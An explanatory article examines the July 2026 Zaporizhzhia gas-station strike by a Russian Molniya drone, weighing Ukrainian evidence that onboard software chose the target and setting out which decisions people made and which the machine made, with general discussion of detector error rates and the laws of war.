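# Human-set destination and machine-chosen target in the July 2026 Zaporizhzhia drone strike

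## What happened at the Zaporizhzhia gas station on 6 July 2026?

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian attack drone flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, crashed into a wall on its way to a gas station and exploded. The blast killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. In the first reports, the strike looked like another of the Russian air attacks that have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians since the full-scale invasion of 2022.

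The drone's unusual targeting method came out seven weeks later, when The New York Times published *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) on 24 August, which the San Juan Daily Star reprinted. According to the article, human operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and once it got close, onboard software was to pick the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

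The gas station was the drone's destination, the place its operators programmed it to fly to. Propane tanks were probably its target class, the kind of object its software could recognise and strike. The last step is the object choice, in which the machine selects one tank from the objects near the destination. This account comes from Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and a forensic team, who had wreckage to examine and say they could read the files on the drone's computer.

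### The strike

Zaporizhzhia was already under heavy attack that week. On 3 July guided bombs killed one person at a business in the city, and that evening drones killed a worker at a branch of the delivery company Nova Poshta. More strikes damaged an apartment block on 4 July.

On the morning of 6 July, Ivan Fedorov, head of the regional administration, warned residents about drones, and twenty minutes later he reported explosions. Shortly before ten, *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* (Соцкова, 2026) reported his statement that Russian forces had been attacking the city's gas stations since early morning and that one strike had injured three people. It is unclear whether this was the strike that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy. The emergency service later said the fatal attack also happened in the morning, but several stations had come under fire by then.

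The drone that killed them arrived in a group of about six. None was transmitting a radio signal, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the independent Russian news outlet's summary of Kramer's article. On its way to the station, the drone failed to get around an apartment building. It hit a wall and detonated close to people sheltering there, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), an account from the drone trade press. Kramer describes Bubynets running for her life as the drone came down, and a hail of shrapnel.

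Bubynets was a second-year student of accounting and taxation at Zaporizhzhia National University. She also had a job, and she danced. *У неї було багато планів* (Лютіков, 2026) quotes the university's notice of her death, which describes her as a hard-working student with many plans. Hospital staff declared her dead. Svirin and Karpiy later died of their wounds.

The official figures moved during the day, though they fit together. In the afternoon the emergency service gave one woman dead and ten people injured, as Шподарева (2026), in *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, reported. By half past nine in the evening the count was two dead and nine injured: the second death was that of a man of 41, evidently Svirin. The injured were five women, three men and a boy of eight, and five of them were in hospital, according to the later report by Шподарева (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок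 удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. Both counts make eleven people in all. Karpiy was presumably one of the three injured men, and his death would leave three dead and eight injured survivors. (The evening statement has Bubynets as 18. Kramer and Meduza both have 19.)

The exact point of impact is less clear. Fedorov said that evening that the drone had struck the grounds of the gas station and damaged cars there, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026). Kramer and DroneXL say it hit a wall while still trying to reach the station. Their account of the last seconds of the flight is probably more reliable, since it draws on the people who examined the debris. Fedorov was passing on early information, and even the injured boy's reported age changed that day from eleven to eight. The two accounts may also be compatible, because a wall at the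 edge of the forecourt would fit both.

The drone did not hit a propane tank or a pump in either version. Kramer writes that it chose its target once it was close, but it is unclear whether the software had selected a particular tank before the crash. Either way, the explosion that killed the three people happened at a spot that the operators had not programmed and that, as far as anyone can tell, the software had not selected.

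### The drone

The Molniya (Russian for "lightning") is a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers. It resembles a model aeroplane and flies one way, carrying an explosive charge into whatever it hits. Because it has fixed wings, it must keep moving forward to stay in the air, which probably makes late corrections between tall buildings harder.

Operators usually fly these drones in one of two ways. A pilot can steer using the drone's camera feed, sending commands over a radio link or fibre-optic cable, or the crew can enter coordinates before launch and let the drone fly to them. Piloting has become dangerous in this war because each side hunts the other's drone pilots. Preset coordinates spare the pilot that danger, but a drone that only follows coordinates cannot detect that its target is twenty metres to the left of them.

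Both armies have for some time used last-mile guidance, in which a pilot selects a target on the screen and software steers the drone onto it over the final stretch. According to the Ukrainian account, the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia selected their targets while nobody was watching through the camera. This is why people discuss the case in terms of autonomous weapons, which are weapons that, once someone has activated them, select and attack targets without further human action.

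Ukrainian officials believe the flights were tests. They told the Times that Russia has been trying out such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Local air-defence officials say the drones have targeted pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, as well as military recruitment centres, but they do not know why Russia chose these for practice. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can correct them, which would make even a drone's failure to get past an apartment building useful to them.

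The pumps and propane tanks may have been chosen partly because they are exposed. A station's main fuel tanks lie underground, as the fuel-market consultant Serhii Kuiun points out in the Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026). The pumps stand in the open, and so do tanks of liquefied gas unless the owner has walled them in. This makes them visible to a camera, and a small charge can damage them. Their exposure would not explain why Russia wanted to hit gas stations at all.

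### A summer of attacks on gas stations

The 6 July drone strike was part of a much larger campaign against gas stations, and most of the weapons Russia used in it did not rely on software to choose what to hit. On 3 July a Geran, a long-range attack drone weighing about 200 kilograms, hit the roof of a station in Pyriatyn, hundreds of kilometres from the fighting, and injured six people. Two days later a strike on a station in Izium, apparently with rocket artillery, killed a 19-year-old who worked there. On 26 July Russian forces hit the last working station on the highway between Kharkiv and Poltava, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Last gas station between Kharkiv, Poltava destroyed as Russian attacks kill 9* (2026).

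Counts of attacks in the campaign depend on the source and on what is counted. The Centre for Information Resilience, a nonprofit that investigates war crimes, recorded 15 attacks on Ukrainian gas stations in May and 66 in June. Ukrainian officials put the total for June and July at more than 200, or about three a day, according to *Russia's new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a CNN report from 31 July.

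Zaporizhzhia had a large share of the strikes on gas stations. The city is about 14 kilometres from the front, and Russia's smaller drones can now fly far enough to reach well into it. Regina Kharchenko, the acting mayor, told CNN that 54 strikes had targeted gas stations in the city in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people and injuring 29. Her figure counts strikes, not stations, which helps to explain why the French researcher Clément Molin had mapped only 15 damaged stations in the whole of Zaporizhzhia region. It also includes strikes by piloted drones along with any by drones that chose their own targets, so it doesn't measure how often Russia used the new software.

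Three people died from the strike of 6 July. *Росія вдарила по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reports that another strike on a station in the city killed one person and injured three on 9 July. These are probably the four deaths in the mayor's count. If so, one drone that missed its station caused three of the four deaths, and 52 of the 54 strikes killed nobody.

Ukrainian officials had already linked attacks on gas stations to AI. In early May Ihor Terekhov, the mayor of Kharkiv, reported 15 strikes on 11 of the city's stations within a week. He said that Russia was using the V2U, another attack drone with an onboard computer, and had programmed it specifically to hit gas stations, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says* (2026). By late June, before the strike that killed Bubynets, stations in Zaporizhzhia had begun to install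 their own protection, according to 24 Канал's *В Запорожье внедряют систему защиты АЗС* (2026). Elsewhere, owners were removing liquefied-gas tanks or encasing them in concrete.

Ukrainians give several reasons for the campaign. Kharchenko calls it deliberate terrorism against facilities with no military significance. Viktor Kevliuk, a defence analyst, thinks Russia mainly wants to disrupt civilian life and restrict fuel supplies near the front. He adds that Ukrainian troops also rely heavily on commercial stations, which matters for the stations' legal status. Kuiun sees a propaganda motive. Ukrainian strikes on refineries had left Russian drivers queuing for fuel, and in his view pictures of burning Ukrainian stations let Moscow show that Ukraine was suffering too.

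Ukraine was also hitting gas stations in Russia. By 27 July, its forces had attacked stations 43 times that month in the Belgorod region and eight times in the Kursk region, according to a tally by the Russian outlet Agentstvo that Gwara Media reported. Ivan Stupak, a former officer of Ukraine's security service, told the Kyiv Independent that those strikes were meant to cut the fuel supply of Russian troops attacking from Belgorod.

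Meduza's summary contains no official Russian response to the claims about 6 July, and neither Paton Walsh and colleagues nor the Kyiv Independent quote a Russian official on the wider campaign. In July, the Russian drone unit Rubicon publicly claimed such attacks in a video of nine strikes on gas stations in the Kharkiv and Sumy regions. The video is not evidence of who or what guided the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

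### The rules that apply

Kharchenko's statement that the stations have no military significance is also a legal claim. The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, govern how parties to an armed conflict may fight, and they bind both sides regardless of who started the war. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to verify the target, keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and call off the attack if it proves unlawful.

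## How do investigators know that a machine chose the target?

How those rules apply to the strike depends partly on whether software was going to choose what the drone hit. Ukrainian investigators have strong evidence that nobody was piloting the drone, and fairly good evidence that its software could pick out an object on its own. They have published no evidence that the software had picked one before the crash.

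Air-defence commanders first surmised that an AI system was guiding the drones when they noticed that the wrecks in Zaporizhzhia had Nvidia computers and no antennas. Kramer reports that further investigation confirmed this. The confirmation seems to have come mostly from the drones' computer files.

### What the investigators found

The drones had no antennas, so no pilot was steering them by radio. A pilot could still have steered them through a fibre-optic cable. Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya this summer, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). But none of the accounts of the Zaporizhzhia wrecks mentions a cable or a spool, so this is probably not what happened. A drone that flies to preset coordinates also needs no antenna, as DroneXL points out. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes the missing antennas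 and the computers together as only one indication that the drones were autonomous.

An explosion can destroy an antenna, so its absence from the debris does not prove that the drone flew without one. Observations of the flight provide a separate check. Ukrainian air-defence officials say that no drone in the group of about six was transmitting. This also counts against last-mile guidance over a radio link, because a pilot who selects a target on a screen needs the drone to send pictures until that moment. The group's size adds little evidence that a machine chose the target, because drones that transmit nothing are not coordinating by radio and may simply have taken off one after another on the same route.

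The drone had no link to the ground, so nobody could watch the camera's pictures, and they must have been meant for the onboard computer. This was a Jetson Orin, a Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars and is designed for uses such as robotics and computer vision. DroneXL argues that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for one. That seems right, but a drone can use a camera and a computer for purposes other than choosing a target. Russia had earlier fitted Molniyas with machine vision to keep them on course when the radio link dropped at low altitude, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya drones add machine vision tracking*. 19FortyFive reports that the reconnaissance version of the Molniya carried a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer. On some test flights of the V2U, which has the same Nvidia module, the software handled only the last mile.

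Investigators also found images of terrain on the module. The drone could compare these with the view from its camera to stay on course without satellite navigation. The Ukrainian research group Molfar notes in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) that the American Tomahawk cruise missile already had such a system in the 1980s. The terrain images explain how the drone could find its way to the gas station, but they are not evidence that it would choose a target once it arrived.

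The code is the main evidence that the machine chose the target, because every other finding is compatible with a drone that never chooses an object. Ukrainian officials say that the module had no encryption and that they could read what kinds of target the software had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

The readable code, which DroneXL calls proof of what the hardware was doing, is better evidence of what the hardware could do. The V2U flights suggest that operators can change how much they leave to the software from one flight to the next, and a file on the computer would not by itself show how this drone's operators had set it up on the morning of 6 July.

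It is also not quite clear which drone's computer the officials read. Kramer writes of the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", and Meduza takes this to mean the drone that struck the city that day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says investigators read several modules, some from this attack and some from intact test drones. The Insider says experts found the Nvidia computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. A module can remain identifiable after a blast, since Ukraine's military intelligence has photographed a charred Jetson Orin with a legible label. If the code came from another drone of the same type, it would be reasonable to infer that the drone that killed three people ran the same software, but investigators would not have read that software from the drone itself.

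### Other ways to explain the wreckage

A drone could match much of this evidence without being built to choose an object. It might simply have flown to preset coordinates, or used its camera to navigate and then dived at a fixed point. Or a person might have picked a particular tank from a photograph before launch, so the drone only had to find it.

| Finding | Coordinates only | Image navigation only | Person picked the object from a photograph | Software chooses the object |
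|---|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Camera and Jetson Orin | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Stored terrain images | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Code for kinds of target | Hard to explain | Hard to explain | Hard to explain | Fits |

The weakest of the rival explanations is that the drone was only flying to coordinates. The camera, the computer and the terrain images count against it, as does a statement by Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister and goes by "Flash". He told Radio NV on 7 July that Molniyas of this type have no satellite navigation, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). Without it, a drone needs another way to work out where it is, and the stored images would provide one.

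The Molniyas may instead have used images only to navigate, without choosing an object to strike. This is a more serious rival explanation because Russia appears to have weapons that work this way. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that the developers of the Russian Tyuvik drone say it can strike autonomously after operators have determined the target, and that Russian drone experts say its autopilot relies on preloaded maps and image recognition. If investigators had recovered only the hardware and the terrain images from the Molniyas, this would be the better explanation, since it assumes less. The case against it depends on the code, and therefore on the officials' description of that code.

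The photograph is harder to separate from object choice, because a picture can show either a particular object or a type of object. If it shows one tank at one station, a person has chosen the object and the drone only has to match it. If it shows what tanks look like, the drone has to find one itself. Beskrestnov gave an example of the second case in September. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports him saying that an operator can tell such a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees, "and here's what it looks like". The operator in his example supplies a picture without knowing which warehouse the drone will hit.

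The officials speak of types of target and of training, which suggests that the drone was prepared to find tanks in general, not one particular tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, suggests the same when he calls the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". "Specific objects" could mean individual ones, but a drone that only had to match one photograph would hardly need training in a simulator. Kushnikov's description is more sober than Colonel Minaiev's comparison to living in a "Terminator" film, but the two men do not really disagree about the facts, since people can prepare a drone in advance and still leave it to select which tank to hit.

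### Reports from before the strike

Ukrainians were describing such drones before anyone died at the gas station, so they probably didn't invent the account to fit the deaths. The Molniya tests began in May, after several months of similar tests on the V2U. Beskrestnov later supported the Kharkiv mayor's statement that V2Us had attacked gas stations there.

In late June Ukrainian crews shot down AI-equipped Molniyas near Zaporizhzhia for the first time, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026). Police, National Guard and anti-aircraft units used interceptor drones from the Ukrainian company General Cherry. The crews said that Russia typically launched up to ten of these Molniyas at various times of day. They tentatively identified the operator as the 50th "Varyag" brigade, a Russian drone unit that tests new equipment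 in the area alongside Rubicon.

News of the interceptions came out on 8 and 9 July, just after the strike, but the reports did not connect them with the three deaths. The interceptions are weaker evidence than they may appear, because shooting down a drone does not show how it would have picked its target. A crew can see that a drone flies without a radio link, but neither sUAS News nor Euromaidan Press explains how the crews established how it picked targets. General Cherry was competing for a Pentagon programme, so it also had a commercial reason to publicise the interceptions.

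Euromaidan Press reports, citing Beskrestnov, that the intercepted drone had a separate circuit that would detonate it if someone opened the top cover. Anyone could read the files on its computer, perhaps because the designers counted on the explosive to protect them and did not encrypt them. If the other drones had the same circuit, that would also help explain why investigators depended on the few they could open safely.

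Beskrestnov's own reports came in the week of the strike. On 1 July he wrote that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, and no control antenna, had attacked a Ukrainian facility, as InternetUA reported in *Це поганий знак* (2026). He had seen the same arrangement on the V2U, and he called its appearance on the Molniya a bad sign. At that point he presented full autonomy as the direction in which things were moving. Two days later he posted a picture of what he called the autonomous, AI-enabled version and said that Russia had begun to use it "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia, according to Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*. He warned that drone detectors would no longer save people. He did not say in either post, as these outlets report them, what objects the software could recognise.

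On 7 July, the day after the strike, Beskrestnov told Radio NV that the drones usually run YOLOv5, a freely available object detector, which is a program trained on images to find and label kinds of object in a camera picture. He said the drones follow a route to a designated point and then find the target they need. Kramer's sources described the same division between destination and object choice seven weeks later. Beskrestnov was speaking of the drone type rather than the previous day's wreck, but his word "usually" suggests that Ukrainian specialists had by then examined the software of several drones.

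All of this supports the account of 24 August, but not independently, because Beskrestnov advises the Ukrainian government and may have relied on the same technicians.

Russian sources support the account only indirectly. The Russian Defence Ministry announced on 27 June that its forces had hit two gas stations near Zaporizhzhia with Geran-2 drones, as Мамаев (2026) reported for the state broadcaster Vesti. This is good evidence that Russian commanders were choosing gas stations as destinations, though it concerns another drone. In September the Russian military commentator Alexey Leonkov told Lenta.ru that AI helps Molniya drones operate effectively. This in effect confirms that some Molniyas carry AI, but not that one of them was going to choose its own target on 6 July.

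### What is missing

The forensic evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war with an interest in showing that Russia uses reckless weapons and that Western parts keep reaching them. Its military intelligence runs a public database of such parts. Ukraine's interest is no reason to think that the officials made up the code. But they have described it to journalists and apparently have not published it, and none of the accounts mentions an outside expert who has read it.

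The New York Times checked some of the hardware. Officials showed its reporters the debris of two AI-guided drones, and the reporters photographed the computer inside them and sent the pictures to Nvidia. The company confirmed that they showed a Jetson Orin, and said that it does not sell the module in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. The identification is solid because Nvidia had little to gain from recognising its own product in a Russian weapon. However, the photographs cannot show what software the drones ran. The debris also did not come from the drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy, and Meduza points out that the Times article does not show that drone's wreckage.

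If officials have described the code correctly, it is better proof of Russian experiments with autonomous AI than the Nvidia computer, a Jetson Orin. That computer can run navigation software as well as an object detector, and Ukrainian intelligence has found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that she knew of no better proof than the computer.

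The description of the target as "most likely propane tanks" is also an inference. The officials gave propane tanks as an example of what they found in the code, and local air-defence officials say the tests also targeted pumps. If the software could recognise both, the code would not show which this drone would have attacked.

The biggest gap in the evidence is what the software detected in the last seconds of the flight. The drone may have hit the wall before the station came into view, in which case the software had nothing to choose. Or it may have detected a tank beyond the apartment building, turned towards it and hit the wall in between. The crash is consistent with both explanations. A record of what the detector found in each camera frame could show which is right, if the computer kept one and it survived, but the published accounts don't mention one.

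Some later coverage claims without evidence that the drone chose its target. Tom's Hardware writes that the drone hit the wall instead of "its chosen target". The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, goes further and describes the drone as "independently" selecting and striking the gas station, although people had selected the station. Bondar was more careful, saying that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone equipped with such a system caused civilian deaths, which can be true whether or not the software had selected anything by the time the drone hit the wall.

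## Which decisions did people make, and which did the drone make?

People made most of the decisions before takeoff. They chose the gas station, the kind of object to attack and the route, and left the last part of the flight to software. That part involved several separate tasks, and a drone can be good at one and bad at another.

On 1 July, Beskrestnov divided the work of the Molniya without an antenna into navigation, target search and attack, according to InternetUA. The attack can be divided further, because the software has to select one object, steer towards it and avoid obstacles on the way.

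### Holding the course

A drone without satellite navigation can estimate its position from its speed, heading and flight time, but small errors add up. If the wind pushes it sideways at one metre a second and nothing corrects for this, it will be 600 metres off course after ten minutes.

The drone corrects the drift using stored terrain images. Before launch, someone loads pictures of the ground along the route, each tied to coordinates. In flight, the software compares them with the camera view, finds the position where the two match best, and adjusts the heading. This gives the drone only its position. The software can match the pattern of a street without any label for a street, a house or a tank.

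The matching needs little computing power. According to Molfar, Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does it with an Intel i386, a 1980s processor, in a unit weighing about 20 kilograms. A computer the size of a credit card is now enough, and Molfar says the Molniya is one of several Russian weapons that use a navigation module built around one. Molfar describes finding and classifying possible targets as more demanding, and names the Jetson Orin for that task.

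Matching works badly where the ground looks the same everywhere, or where it has changed since someone took the pictures. The V2U had other equipment to fall back on. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes a downward-facing laser sensor that may have measured the shape of the terrain, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) lists a GPS module and a modem through which a person could fly the drone over the mobile network. Beskrestnov's Molniya had only a camera and a computer. If the drone that crashed on 6 July had the same equipment as the Molniya, it could not check its position with a second instrument, and nobody on the ground could correct it.

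### Learning to recognise a tank

Near the destination, the drone starts using its object detector. Developers train a detector on pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. The detector predicts the boxes and labels, and the training software measures the error and slightly adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce it. The software repeats this many times. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose training error is the sum of three parts: wrong labels, badly placed boxes, and errors about whether an object is present.

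After training, the detector turns each camera image into a list of boxes. Each box has a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The detector can only label the kinds of object that its developers chose.

All this takes many labelled pictures. VisDrone, a public collection that many researchers use, has 6,471 training images taken by drones over 14 Chinese cities and 471,266 labelled objects in total, according to *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026). Its ten categories are all people or vehicles, so training a detector for propane tanks requires other pictures. Russian units presumably have some, since piloted drones film the gas stations they attack. But Kushnikov's remark that the drone was trained in virtual reality suggests that at least some of the training material came from a simulator.

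Simulators are attractive because they produce labels automatically. The position of each tank is already recorded in the simulator, and developers can change the light, angle and distance as they like. But a detector learns whatever separates tanks from everything else in the simulated scenes, which may not be what separates them in a real city. If the simulated tanks are all clean and white and little else is, the detector may come to rely on whiteness. It could then miss a rusty tank or mistake a white van for a tank. Testing it in the same simulator would not expose the problem.

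Recent evidence suggests that testing detection systems on computer-generated images can give misleading results. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, tested such systems on both real and generated drone images. In a search for debris on roads, all four systems scored lower on the generated images. In a search for pedestrians and vehicles, four different systems all scored higher on the generated images, and the one that ranked first on the real images did not rank first on the generated ones. The generated scenes also contained too few small objects, although Zhi and colleagues do not claim that this caused the difference in scores.

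The study used images from image generators rather than a flight simulator, and used them for testing rather than training, so it does not show how well the Molniya's training worked. It does suggest that a good result on artificial scenes is weak evidence of performance on real ones, because artificial scenes can lead to either overestimates or underestimates. A developer who wanted to know how such a drone performs over a city would need real pictures or real flights, which fits the Ukrainian view that the flights over Zaporizhzhia were tests.

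### How often do detectors get it wrong?

Objects seen from the air are often tiny, and in the VisDrone dataset 68% of them cover less than 32 by 32 pixels. Detectors reduce an image's resolution in several steps, which can erase small objects. Lei and colleagues point out that an object of 16 by 16 pixels shrinks to less than a single sample at the coarsest level. When they added a finer level, their detector's score on small objects rose by 31% over the basic version.

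A gas tank is larger than a pedestrian, and it looks bigger in the picture as the drone approaches. This makes it easier to recognize, but leaves less time to act. Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera takes pictures 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, and that the drone flies at 25 metres a second. A tank five metres long would be about 14 pixels long at 200 metres, eight seconds before the drone reached it, and about 55 pixels long at 50 metres, two seconds before the drone reached it.

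Published scores for detecting objects from drones are still fairly low. *Visual Prototype Conditioned Focal Region Generation for UAV-Based Object Detection* (2026) reports average precisions of 29.8%, 48.1% and 30.8% for a leading detector trained on real VisDrone images. Average precision combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, and a perfect score is 100%.

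None of this gives an error rate for the Molniya, and nobody has published one for propane tanks seen from an attack drone. The task is probably easier than VisDrone, where a detector must find every pedestrian in a crowd, because the drone only has to find one tank. But researchers choose their test images in advance and have time to tune their detectors to them, whereas the drone has to work with whatever its camera shows at low height in a city under attack.

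Developers partly determine the error rate by setting a confidence threshold, a score below which the software ignores a detection. Raising the threshold makes the software reject many of the objects that merely look like tanks, but it also makes the software miss more real tanks.

A threshold that suits one scene may not suit another. *A2A-UAV* (2026) reports tests of a detector that looked for other drones in the air. It found them with scores between 0.91 and 1.00 by day, and between 0.76 and 0.98 at night, when they were little more than spots of light. A threshold of 0.95 would have kept most of the clear daytime detections but rejected correct ones at night. The detector also mistook bits of background for distant drones. The score is a number the program has learned to produce, and it can be high for the wrong object, so a score of 0.9 does not mean the detection has a 90% chance of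 being right.

A worked example shows how the two kinds of mistake combine. **All the figures in it are invented.** Suppose that a gas station has 2 propane tanks and 40 other objects in view, such as cars, pumps, bins and signs. The detector finds 90% of tanks and mistakes 2% of the other objects for tanks. On average it will then produce:

- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 right detections
- 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 wrong detections

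About 31% of the detections are wrong (0.8 of 2.6). The share is this high, even though the detector is wrong about only one object in fifty, because there are twenty times as many other objects as tanks. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), on detecting drones in different seasons and weather, reports these two kinds of error as the false negative rate and the false discovery rate. The false negative rate is the share of real objects that a detector misses, here 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of its detections that are wrong, here 31%.

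Changing the threshold might affect the same invented scene as follows. The last column assumes that the detector misses each tank independently of the other.

| Threshold | Tanks found | Other objects mistaken for tanks | Right detections | Wrong detections | Share of detections that are wrong | Chance of missing both tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 10% | 1.96 | 4.0 | 67% | 0.04% |
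| Medium | 90% | 2% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 31% | 1% |
| High | 70% | 0.5% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 12.5% | 9% |

A person sets the threshold, probably long before the flight, and it affects every object choice the software makes afterwards. They will prefer a low threshold if they mainly want the drone to hit something, or a high one if they worry about hitting the wrong thing. The threshold the Molniya used is not public.

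The choice of destination also matters. If the owner of the station in the example had removed both tanks, the detector would still produce 0.8 detections on average, all of them wrong, with about a 55% chance of at least one. Operators who send such a drone to a place without tanks therefore guarantee that any target it picks is a mistake, however good the detector is.

Molfar argues that even a 25% error rate would hardly matter to the attacker, because these weapons are cheap and Russia can send many of them. That is plausible, especially since Meduza reports that the Molniyas came to Zaporizhzhia in waves. But for people on the ground, more drones with the same error rate means more explosions in the wrong place.

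### Choosing one tank and steering to it

If the detector finds three possible tanks, the software picks one using a rule written by programmers, such as choosing the highest score, the largest box, or the first detection above the threshold. The accounts of the Molniya don't include its rule, so knowing the layout of the station would not be enough to work out which tank it would have attacked.

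The rule also determines how the 31% in the example translates into risk for the person standing next to a bin. If real tanks usually score higher than objects that resemble them, a drone that takes the highest score will pick the wrong object less than 31% of the time. A drone that takes the first detection might do worse, because it may detect a parked van before a tank.

Once the software has picked an object, it steers the drone to keep that object near a fixed point in the picture. Last-mile guidance uses the same steering, which works the same way whether a person or a program picked the object. The drone has to get close because the Molniya carries at most five kilograms of explosive, according to 24 Канал. A charge that size can easily kill people nearby but may do little to a steel tank if it goes off against the building next door. This is probably one reason for adding object choice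 to a drone that could already find the station.

Beskrestnov has since described target classes broader than tanks. In September, Lenta.ru quoted him as saying that the Russians load the parameters of the targets they want, including certain buildings and vehicles, into the Molniyas. If so, people change the class of target, but the drone still searches for a target, chooses it and steers toward it.

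### Getting past buildings

Avoiding a wall is a different problem from recognising a tank. A detector reports only the kinds of object it has learned, but to avoid collisions a drone needs to know how far away every surface is, including those the detector was not trained to recognise. A single camera does not measure distance directly. Software can estimate it from how the picture changes as the drone moves, but this is hard at speed, and a plain wall has few details to track.

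It is unclear whether the Molniya had any such function. Press accounts say that it failed to get round the building, which could mean that it tried to turn too late or that nothing on board reacted to the building. The equipment that Beskrestnov described makes the second reading quite plausible. Even the V2U's laser sensor pointed down at the ground, so it would not have detected a wall ahead. Long War Journal, citing Beskrestnov, reports that Russia had begun to train the V2U to dodge Ukrainian interceptor drones, but that is a different task from flying between apartment blocks.

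The drone could have hit the same wall for other reasons. The programmed route may have passed too low over the neighbourhood. The image matching may have left the drone a few dozen metres off a safe route. Or the software may already have been steering towards a tank and taken a shorter path. In the first case people made the mistake, and in the other two the software did, although people had decided to rely on it.

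### Who or what decided

The table lists the decisions behind the flight, assuming the Ukrainian account is right. "Reported" means Ukrainian officials or experts have said it. "Inferred" means it follows from what they have said or is likely given how such drones work.

| Decision | Who or what decided | When | On what information | Known or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site (the destination) | Operators, perhaps on orders | Before launch | Unknown; presumably maps or aerial pictures | Human choice reported; information inferred |
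| Target class | People who trained and loaded the software | During training and before launch | Training pictures, at least partly simulated | Training reported; propane tanks only "most likely" |
| Time of launch | Launch crew or their commanders | Morning of 6 July | Unknown | Inferred |
| Route | People programmed it; software held the drone to it | Before launch, then throughout the flight | Stored terrain images and the camera picture | Reported; the exact route is unknown |
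| Individual object | Left to the software | Near the destination | Camera picture and what the detector had learned | Design reported; **not carried out, and perhaps never made** |
| Path around obstacles | People through the route; then software, if it had such a function | Before launch and in the last seconds | Camera picture at most | Crash reported; cause unknown |
| Cancellation | The crew until launch; afterwards no person | Before launch only | What the crew knew at that point | Inferred from the missing radio link |

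People made more of the decisions than the phrase "guided entirely by AI" in Kramer's headline suggests. The software could correct the drone's course along a route people had set and choose among objects of a class people had specified. As far as anyone has reported, it could not switch from the gas station to another target across the city.

However, the people's information was already several minutes old when the drone reached the city. At an assumed 90 kilometres an hour, the drone would have needed more than nine minutes to fly the 14 kilometres from the front, and longer if the crew launched it from well behind the line. In that time, a car could pull in or a group of people could take shelter. A person could in principle have taken over the V2U through the mobile network, but the Molniya's crew had no known way to take control of their drone.

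The software may have been able to cancel the attack by itself, for example if it found no object above the threshold, but none of the accounts mentions this. A fixed-wing drone that cancelled its attack over a city would still have to come down, and there are few places where it could do so harmlessly. The explosion probably required no decision in flight, since the simplest explanation is that a fuse set off the charge on impact. Meduza reports that some of the AI-equipped drones failed to detonate.

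### An error of flight

A drone makes an error of choice when it goes for the wrong object, such as a van that its detector has labelled as a tank, and an error of flight when it fails to get where it is going. By the Ukrainian account, the failure on 6 July was an error of flight. The drone did not get past an apartment building, so it never carried out its choice of object, if its software had made one.

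A better detector would therefore probably not have saved Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy. Even if the software had recognised tanks perfectly, the drone could still have hit the wall. The 31% in the worked example, or any real figure like it, measures a general danger of such drones but does not explain these three deaths.

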